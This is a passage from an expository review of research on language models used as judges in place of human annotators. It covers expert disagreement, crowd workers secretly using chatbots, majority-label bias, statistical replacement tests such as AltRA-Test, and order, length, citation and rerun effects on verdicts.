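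The judges and the students found fault in different places. With two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores for comprehensiveness to the step on legitimate aims. The students saw the most serious problems in the last step, where the Court weighs free expression against practical needs. In one Turkish case, the Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies sent to inmates. GPT-5.4 missed this point. A developer who relied on the judges to find weaknesses might therefore work on the wrong step.

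### Choosing between research proposals

Raters can compare an answer with a court's published reasoning, but they have no such reference for research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

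Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward the figure was 49%, so discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only those preferences for which the researcher's two scores were also at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

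The estimate is not circular, because the selection used one researcher's confidence and scores, while the agreement figure came from two others who had not joined that researcher's discussion. A more common method, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Both figures describe clear cases. Across all the proposals, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance.

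The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal in 60% of pairs, and the worst did so in about 41%. Because there were few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

Some of the gap seems to come from the models judging how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told raters not to focus on that. The models often did this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If this figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it chose the researchers' favourite in only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.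 The sample is small, but a judge that scores well below chance is probably applying a different standard rather than guessing.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had much opportunity to think. One reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. Another suggested letting models debate, since the researchers could. The objection has some support, because Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

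A judge's score also depends on which experts supply the labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026) scores judges' verdicts on research proposals twice, first against labels derived from reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and then against labels from experts who saw only the proposals. The two sets of labels can legitimately differ, since conference reviewers normally read a finished paper and may object to flaws that a proposal would not reveal. Measured against the experts' labels, Llama 3.3 70B with the standard prompt recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so a laboratory using it to screen ideas would have approved almost all of them. A harsher prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it recognised to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%.

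### Crowd workers who use models

Crowd workers' ratings are cheaper than experts', but since 2023 it has been less certain that people produce them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an older Mechanical Turk task, collecting 46 summaries of medical paper abstracts from 44 workers. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed from summaries by ChatGPT, and recorded keystrokes to see which workers had pasted in their text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

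That range comes from different ways of classifying the same summaries. The small sample adds an error of about 14 percentage points in either direction to the estimated share among such workers. A model also saves a lot of time on summarising. A worker who only has to click on the better of two answers gains less by pasting both into a chatbot, so the share may be lower for ordinary labelling.

In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers on Prolific, another recruitment site, used a language model for a similar task. Asking workers not to use one and blocking copy and paste cut the share by about half, so researchers can reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

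Labels that workers copy from a model can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge agrees with workers on 70% of items when the workers decide for themselves, and on 90% when they copy a verdict from a similar model. If 40% of the labels come from models, measured agreement is 78% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90%), eight points above the judge's real agreement with people. Inter-annotator agreement also rises, because workers who consult the same chatbot tend to give the same answer. The usual check on label quality would therefore not catch the problem.

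It is less clear how crowd workers' secret use of ChatGPT affects accuracy comparisons. Gilardi and colleagues used trained students' labels as the benchmark, so any secret use would have narrowed ChatGPT's lead over the crowd workers.

### What a majority label hides

Researchers who have several labels for an item usually keep the one most annotators chose. This works well when the annotators who disagreed were careless, but badly when they had a reason to see the item differently.

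Suppose 100 people decide whether a post is offensive. Fourteen of the 70 people in one group (20%) say it is, and so do 24 of the 30 in another (80%). That makes 38 people, so the majority label is "not offensive". A judge that gives this label is correct by the usual measure, but it agrees with 80% of the larger group and only 20% of the smaller one. If the same pattern holds across a dataset, a judge can match every majority label and still disagree with most of the smaller group.

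Low agreement among annotators can be informative. For example, some of the disagreement over the DICES-990 safety conversations is surely error, but people also differ about what is unsafe.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how annotators will split. They used five datasets on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. For each item, they compared the share of annotators who chose a label with the share the model predicted. If three of five annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts that everyone will, the model has the right majority label but an error of 0.4.

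The study compared conventional chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with a single checkable answer, as in mathematics and programming. On a random sample of items, many of them uncontroversial, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the split among human annotators in 62% of comparisons. On items where between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, they came closer in only 18%. Longer reasoning did not significantly improve their results on these items.

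Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since conventional models did better on the contested items in 70% of comparisons when prompted to think step by step. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on tasks with one right answer may leave a model poorly suited to questions with several defensible answers. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may have changed, but developers still train most leading models to reason in this way.

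An operator can estimate how annotators would split on an item by asking the model for a label ten times and counting the answers, or by asking it directly what proportion of annotators would choose each label. On contested items, the direct question gave a better estimate in 98% of comparisons. Repeated answers therefore mostly show how sure the model is of its own answer and do not imitate a group of different people. They usually worked better, though, for predicting only the majority label.

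On the random sample, giving the model five labelled examples brought its predictions closer to the split among human annotators in 80% of comparisons on hate speech, but in none on chatbot preferences, the task model judges do most.

### Asking a model to answer for a group

Even if a model correctly predicts that 38% of people will find a post offensive, its operator does not learn who they are. The operator might try to recover the missing views by telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group.

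In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) had four models answer open questions in the role of people with 16 demographic identities, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 human participants. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined a group would say than to what its members said about themselves. The models' answers also varied less than the members' own, which is what "flatten" in the title refers to.

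Using a name typical of a group instead of the group's label made the portrayals more accurate, and adding randomness to the output made them more varied, but neither change fully solved the problem. The models tested, which included GPT-4, are now old. The study also concerns models that stand in for survey participants, while a judge usually has no assigned identity. Its results are still a reason to be wary of replacing a varied group of annotators with one model assigned several identities.

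Models with no assigned identity are also culturally biased. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) asked three open models for advice in everyday situations, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present, and checked the answers against published descriptions of customs in 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the answers fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the customs of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

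However, when the prompt named the country but misstated its custom, only 16% to 43% of the answers fitted the real custom, fewer than when the prompt gave no cultural information. An operator who writes a mistaken belief about a group into a judge's instructions can expect the judge to apply it. The study's standard also simplifies by assigning each country one custom per situation, although people within a country differ.

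That study used two other models as judges and gave them the documented custom. Each judge had a kappa of 0.72 or 0.73 with three annotators, and the two had a kappa of 0.88 with each other. The judges of legal reasoning also agreed with each other more than with people on comprehensiveness. A second model's agreement with the first is therefore weaker evidence than a second person's agreement would be.

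## Statistical tests of whether a model can replace an annotator

An operator can use agreement rates to compare judges, but not to decide whether a particular judge is good enough to replace annotators. Since 2025, researchers have proposed three statistical tests that give a yes-or-no answer for one judge on one task. Each checks whether agreement stays within an accepted margin when the judge replaces an annotator.

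### Why accuracy against the majority is not enough

The usual check is to take the label that most annotators chose and count how often the judge matches it. Whether the judge's score is good depends on how often a typical annotator matches the majority of the others, which varies by task. A judge that scores 75% would make the labels much worse if a typical annotator scores 95%, but would be a slight improvement if a typical annotator scores only 70%.

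In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tested GPT-4o on naming the relationship between two associated words, with 16 labels to choose from. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed their replacement test, because two annotators agreed with each other only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed.

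### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. It works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.)
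3. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε, where ε is a margin in the judge's favour. If the result is significant, after a correction for running several tests, the judge wins against that annotator.
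5. Repeat for every annotator. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge is closer to the other annotators on 15, the person set aside is closer on 20, and they are equal on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. With a margin of 0.1, the t statistic is −0.84 (p ≈ 0.2), and the judge does not win. With a margin of 0.2, it is −2.5 (p < 0.01), and the judge wins, even though the person did better on more items. A win therefore means only that the judge is not much worse than the person.

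The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of margin. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. In their data, nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. The recommended margin is largest for experts because they are expensive, so an operator gains more by replacing them and may accept a larger loss of quality. The test thus combines a measurement with a decision about money, and two operators with the same data could reasonably reach different conclusions.

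Researchers can also read too much into a pass. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) used the test on two labelling tasks, and for one of them described the judge as "statistically indistinguishable" from the annotators because it passed. The description was harmless there because the judge had matched the annotators perfectly. But the judge also passed on the other task, where it agreed with the annotators noticeably more than they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.44 versus 0.29).

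Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Five passed on labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, such as how many colours a lesion had, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

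The failure on MT-Bench is surprising, because Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators there about as often as they agreed with each other. Sparse data may partly explain the failure. The MT-Bench sample had 120 items with about two human labels each, so setting one annotator aside usually left a single person for comparison. When the remaining annotators are few or disagree strongly, the comparison is noisy and the judge seldom wins. A judge can therefore fail the test because it is worse than the annotators, or only because the data are too limited or noisy to establish that it isn't.

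Another weakness of the test is that it uses raw agreement, so a judge can pass by repeating the most common score. In SummEval, annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was the only model that gave top scores nearly as often, and it passed on consistency. Yet across the whole dataset, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels when the labels are this uneven.

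Finally, each annotator has to label a good number of items, because the test compares the judge with each annotator separately. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each. That is far too few for a t-test, so the researchers left out the count of wins and reported only how often the judge did at least as well as the annotator it was compared with.

### The Statistical Turing Test

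In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) ask whether a judge can join a group of annotators without changing how much the group agrees. They replace each annotator in turn with the judge and recompute Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works with several raters. The judge passes if alpha neither rises nor falls by more than a set margin. The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who rated the same items, multiplied by a fraction that the researcher chooses.

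GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings and failed on ratings of whether politicians' statements were true. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the greater difficulty of checking facts, but their figures give little support to this. On the political statements, agreement (alpha) was 0.098 for the human group and 0.100 with the judge included. Replacing one annotator's labels with random ones lowered alpha only to 0.090, well within the average margin of 0.034, because one replacement makes little difference in a group of 43. The model failed because the measurements were too variable to establish equivalence. A pass would also have meant little, because the judge's result was so close to that of random labels.

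### AltRA-Test

In many datasets, different people label different items, or the records don't identify who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such data. Three of the six researchers, including Calderon, had developed the Alternative Annotator Test. Of the 20 datasets in the new study, 11 did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item but does not use the annotators' identities. It draws a random sample of items the same size as the original set, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels at random for each item drawn. It then copies each panel of three labels, replacing one human label with the judge's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha across all the items, once for the human panels and once for the mixed panels. The main experiments repeated this procedure, called bootstrapping,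 300 times to measure how much the result depends on the particular items and labels drawn.

The mixed panels may agree slightly less than the human ones. The permitted loss is

ε = 0.1 × (3 / k) × (1 − α_human)

where k is the number of labels in a panel and α_human is the alpha of the human panels. With panels of three, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − α_human), or a tenth of the human disagreement. It shrinks for larger panels because one replacement then has less effect.

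For each of the 300 rounds, the computer calculates

α_mixed − α_human + ε

and the judge passes if the fifth percentile of these values is above zero. In other words, the loss must stay within the margin in about 95% of the rounds, and an average loss within the margin is not enough.

On SummEval, human agreement is 0.60, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 and the mixed panels need an alpha above 0.56. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the panels that included GPT-5.6 Terra had an alpha of 0.54, and this judge failed. The three Gemini models, each with its best prompt, were all inside the margin on average:

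| Judge | Alpha of mixed panels | Average distance inside the margin | Fifth percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 | pass |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.01 | pass |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.02 | fail |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed the test because its average loss of 0.02 was so close to the limit that 300 items were too few to rule out a true loss above it.

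The margin is also a little wider than it looks, because only two of the three pairs of labels in a panel of three involve the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as annotators do, a mixed alpha of 0.56 means that its agreement with people is about 0.54, since (0.60 + 2 × 0.54) / 3 = 0.56. The judge may therefore disagree with an annotator about 15% more than another annotator would.

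### How often judges pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every format. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge used its best prompt for each dataset, this rose to 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge near the passing threshold several chances to pass. An operator who has tried several prompts should test the best one on new items.

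Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed for star ratings of restaurant reviews, including models small enough to run on a laptop. None passed for how persuasive an argument was, how hateful a post was, how well a caption fitted a photograph, or how lonely the writer of a text seemed. For loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, which left a margin of only 0.01, and the best mixed panels reached 0.69.

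Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, the same as Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google. The totals are not quite comparable because the GPT-5.6 models were not tested on the audio and video tasks, which are easy to pass because human agreement on them was at most 0.05.

In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the mixed panels agreed more than the human ones. Higher agreement is a good sign only if the labels are also right. The researchers could check this on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which contains human labels for small photographs whose correct labels are known. The average annotator was 94% accurate. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is strong evidence for a task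 with definite answers, but the check can't be repeated for most of the work that judges do.

The researchers also simulated annotators and judges with known error rates. With 200 items, 98% of the judges that made fewer errors than the annotators passed the test, as did about 1% of those that made more. With 100 items, 88% of the better judges passed. On tasks with only two labels, just 82% of the better judges passed with 200 items. In the real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass. An operator can often run the test with about 100 items and 300 human labels, although a judge close to the limit will need more.

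The two tests for replacing an annotator gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases on the nine datasets where both could be used. Similar numbers of judges passed each test, 44 for AltRA-Test and 42 for the older test with a margin of 0.1, but they were often different judges. On a dataset about detecting irony, nine judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Irony and safety have no correct labels that could show which test was right. AltRA-Test did better in the simulations, but operators should probably treat a judge that passes only one test as borderline.

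Passing the test supports replacing only one annotator in a panel of three, but an operator who wants to save money will usually replace all three. Suppose the annotators choose between two labels, are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Their majority vote is then right about 90% of the time. A judge as good as one annotator is right only 80% of the time, and asking it three times helps little if it repeats its mistakes.

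### Low agreement and shared errors

The margin grows as annotators disagree more, so that the test can cover subjective tasks. When annotators hardly agree, a judge can pass even if its labels have nothing to do with the items. In the simulations, a judge that gave random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

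This follows from the formula. A random judge has an alpha of about zero with everyone, so putting it in a panel of three cuts the panel's alpha to about a third of the human alpha. If human alpha is 0.20, the loss is 0.13 and the margin is 0.08, so the judge fails. If human alpha is 0.05, the loss is 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so the judge passes. The loss equals the margin at a human alpha of about 0.13. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which leaves some room for error.

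Five of their own datasets fall below that level, and most of these record which of two generated images, videos or voices people prefer. At least four of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16 passes are on these five datasets. Some of the human ratings in earlier studies would also fall below that level, including the law students' scores for the comprehensiveness of GPT-5.4's legal reasoning.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a meaningful result either, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators agrees with them and passes. Omar and colleagues simulated a partly shared bias, in which half of everyone's errors fell on the same wrong label. The test still rejected nearly all the judges that made more errors than the annotators. It can therefore rank a judge against annotators who share its bias, but it can't reveal the bias. When only the annotators had the bias, the test accepted 91% of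 the better judges and rejected the rest, because avoiding the annotators' mistakes made a judge agree with them less.

### Judges that ignore a minority

Each of these tests measures a judge against the whole pool of annotators, so larger groups count for more. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, the best possible judge by their measure always gives the majority label, even when the minority has good reasons to disagree.

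Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of annotators with a larger and a smaller group that disagreed about the right labels. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, some despite making more errors than the annotators. When the larger group dominated the pool, judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors. Favoring the larger group is reasonable if the operator wants one shared label per item, but it is a serious fault if the aim is to learn what different people find unsafe or offensive.

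One remedy is to run AltRA-Test separately for each group, drawing the panels only from that group's labels. The researchers did this with DICES-350, which has 123 annotators and records their age, education, gender and race. The four judges that had passed with the whole pool were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx annotators and two other groups.

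These failures are weak evidence that the judges poorly reflect Latinx annotators' views. All were narrow, and a judge that has to pass 13 tests is likely to fail one by chance. But three judges failed in the same group, which is a reason to collect more labels from it. Group-wise testing is expensive because it needs at least three labels per item from every group, and few datasets have anywhere near 123 annotators.

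The other remedy, an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, doesn't require any information about groups. As in the Statistical Turing Test, the judge fails if it changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction, so the test catches a judge that makes the labels more uniform than people would. However, it needs far more data. With a slightly wider margin, a simulated judge exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed in only 7% of runs with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

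The equivalence version also measures only the amount of disagreement, not who disagrees or why. A judge that followed the larger group could pass without representing the smaller group at all, if it made enough random errors to leave overall agreement unchanged.

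## Experiments on order, length, wording and repeated runs

Agreement rates and replacement tests measure how often a judge differs from annotators, but they don't explain why. To find the causes, researchers run controlled experiments in which they change one feature that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, keep the content the same, and count how many verdicts change. Many of these experiments need no human labels, because two verdicts on the same content should match regardless of which verdict is right.

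Some verdicts also change when researchers rerun the same prompt. Careful researchers therefore measure how often this happens and count only the changes beyond that baseline. Otherwise, they can mistake random variation for bias.

### Order of the answers

In the simplest experiment, a researcher asks the judge to compare two answers, then swaps their order and asks again. Suppose the judge first receives a short answer followed by a long one, and returns A, the letter for the first answer. If it returns B after the swap, it has chosen the short answer both times. If it returns A again, it has chosen whichever answer came first.

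Norman and colleagues define position bias as

|P(A wins) − 0.5|

where P(A wins) is the share of verdicts that go to whichever answer came first, counted over both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. On 80 pairs it picks the same answer twice, which gives each position 80 wins. On the other 20 it picks the first answer both times, which gives the first position 40 more. P(A wins) is then 120/200, or 0.60, and the bias is 0.10. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, is 20%.

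In their audit of 21 judges on MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Some of the judges for which they also measured reliability and flip rates:

| Judge | Position bias | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
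| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The two judges with the most position bias also had the highest test–retest reliability. The bias may raise reliability, because repeated runs keep the answers in the same order. A biased judge then keeps choosing the same position on close pairs, where an unbiased judge might change its choice between runs.

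The order of the answers affects a judge's verdict more when the judge can't identify the correct one. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped, but on a quarter of the harder JudgeBench pairs. The two judges that did best on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed very few verdicts on either benchmark.

The published bias figures don't quite fit the definition. Unless a judge calls many ties, its bias can be at most half its flip rate, as it was in the example above. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9% would then allow a bias of only about 0.09, but its published figure exceeds this limit, as do those of eight other judges. The figures would nearly fit if they measured the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice the bias as defined. The ranking of the judges would stay the same, but their true distances from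 an even split may be about half those in the table.

Judging every pair in both orders largely removes position bias from a model's win rate, because each answer appears first equally often. Pairs whose verdict flips with the order still have no clear winner, which would be the case for a quarter of JudgeBench pairs with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The benefit depends on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the number of calls changes the result on only 2% to 4% of pairs.

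### Length and other surface features

In 2023 and 2024, a preference for longer answers was one of the best-known faults of model judges. Norman and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 that style and length account for 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts. In 2024 the developers of AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, released a version that corrects for length. The 2026 audit found almost no length bias. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

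One correlation under one prompt does not prove that the bias has gone, and Norman and colleagues warn that their result might not hold for other prompts or tasks. The correlation also does not separate the effect of length from that of quality. Longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should favour them somewhat.

The correlations are also surprisingly small. In a sample of 2,391 pairs, chance would usually produce a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02, positive or negative, even for a judge unaffected by length. Seventeen of the 21 values are below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so an unusual sample could explain some of this, but there may also be an error in the calculation.

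Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested experimentally how answer length affects judges. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers with a known human preference. For the length test, a language model shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, keeping the content as close to the original as possible. The researchers then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 41% for Qwen3-8B, whose correlation in the audit was only 0.001.

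The benchmark covers 12 biases. For five general-purpose models, these are the percentages of correct verdicts that became wrong after some of the changes:

| Change | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer made longer | 11 | 23 | 31 | 41 | 66 |
| Worse answer given better formatting | 22 | 18 | 14 | 22 | 41 |
| Worse answer made more confident | 6 | 12 | 10 | 18 | 35 |
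| Worse answer given references to authorities | 3 | 11 | 6 | 13 | 28 |
| Prompt states that most people prefer the worse answer | 20 | 15 | 9 | 22 | 44 |
| Worse answer placed first | 10 | 8 | 9 | 46 | 53 |
| All 12 biases | 10 | 12 | 12 | 22 | 35 |

The newer models were much less biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but length still led them to reverse between a tenth and two fifths of their correct verdicts. Three of the four models specially trained as judges did worse overall than every newer general-purpose model.

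These percentages overstate the harm, because the study did not subtract the verdict changes that occur when the same input is rerun. Across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.5%, a drop that is harder to attribute to random variation.

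Rewriting an answer can also change its quality, so Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and kept only the pairs on which it agreed with the original human preference. Of the 500 length pairs, 291 passed. Some of the rejected pairs had probably lost their difference in quality. In others, the added length may have misled Gemini, in which case the check removed some of the most misleading pairs.

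In another test, adding a statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", to the start of the better answer overturned 19% of o4-mini's correct verdicts. These reversals may reflect a bias against women, but an equally irrelevant sentence about the weather might have had the same effect. People who know which features a judge rewards can also exploit this by adding those features to an answer without improving it.

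### Citations and instructions to ignore them

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of correcting this kind of bias by telling the judge to ignore the feature. They took 200 questions that require facts from several articles and made two versions of each answer. One version also displayed source titles, citation marks and similar signs of evidence, but the content was the same, so the right verdict was a tie.

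With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Adding the same amount of other text had less effect than adding source names alone, so length was not the main cause.

The researchers then tested whether judges could still detect a real difference. In 100 further pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The researchers gave the judges these pairs with five prompts, ranging from a plain request for the better answer to a strict prompt that required ties.

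With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time, so the citations did no harm on these pairs. Under a stricter prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose it in 71.5% of comparisons and called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, Claude's rate fell to 11% and GPT-5.5's to 2%. The judges still rarely chose the worse answer, but they had stopped distinguishing between two correct answers of different quality.

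The strictest prompt was meant as a stress test, and few operators would use it. A milder instruction, to judge quality and ignore citations, worked better. On pairs that annotators also considered nearly equal, the judges declared a tie at least 96% of the time. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 had chosen the slightly worse answer, which had citations, in half of these comparisons. Under the milder instruction, the judges still picked the better answer at least 88% of the time on a separate set of 50 financial questions.

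Zhao and colleagues also tried a method with two calls. The first call rewrites both answers as standard records without citations, noting any missing support, and the second compares the records. With this method, five judges chose the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. It cost more than five times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Hiding the citations may not fully explain the result, because the first call also does part of the judging when it notes what is missing.

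### Running the same prompt again

Language models normally choose words with some randomness, which the operator controls with a setting called temperature. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times on the same items with randomness on. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs on MT-Bench was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of items.

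Verdicts vary mostly on close calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The answers in each pair were deliberately similar in quality. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, but the median was only 4% to 6%, and about three in ten pairs got the same verdict all 50 times. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so position bias probably caused some of the changes.

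Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely word each time. This reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One likely reason some variation remains is that a company's servers process many users' requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in a calculation.

Even at temperature zero, some models change their verdicts much more often than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times at that setting. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%.

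*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found much more variation on a newer version of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed between runs on 21.2% of prompts. The two models were almost equal, so many of the comparisons were close. Outcomes changed on 43% of the prompts that had been exact ties in a separate run, but on only about 5% of those with the widest margins.

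GPT-4.1 mini's overall score hardly moved across the three runs (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100) because changes in its favour and against it nearly cancelled out. Relying on a single run is therefore safer when comparing two models than when using each verdict as a training label or a safety warning. Rankings are less reliable when many models have similar scores. The same three runs would have placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

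In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of ten models was nearly the same in every run, but the two Claude Sonnet judges' top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Even with Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically reliable, mainly because the number of prompts was limited, which rerunning the judge can't fix.

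Taking a majority vote over repeated runs modestly improves accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether judges could recognise summaries that contradicted their source. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. Switching off randomness in the models' output lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. For all three models, that loss is no larger than the usual difference between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off randomness harms performance.

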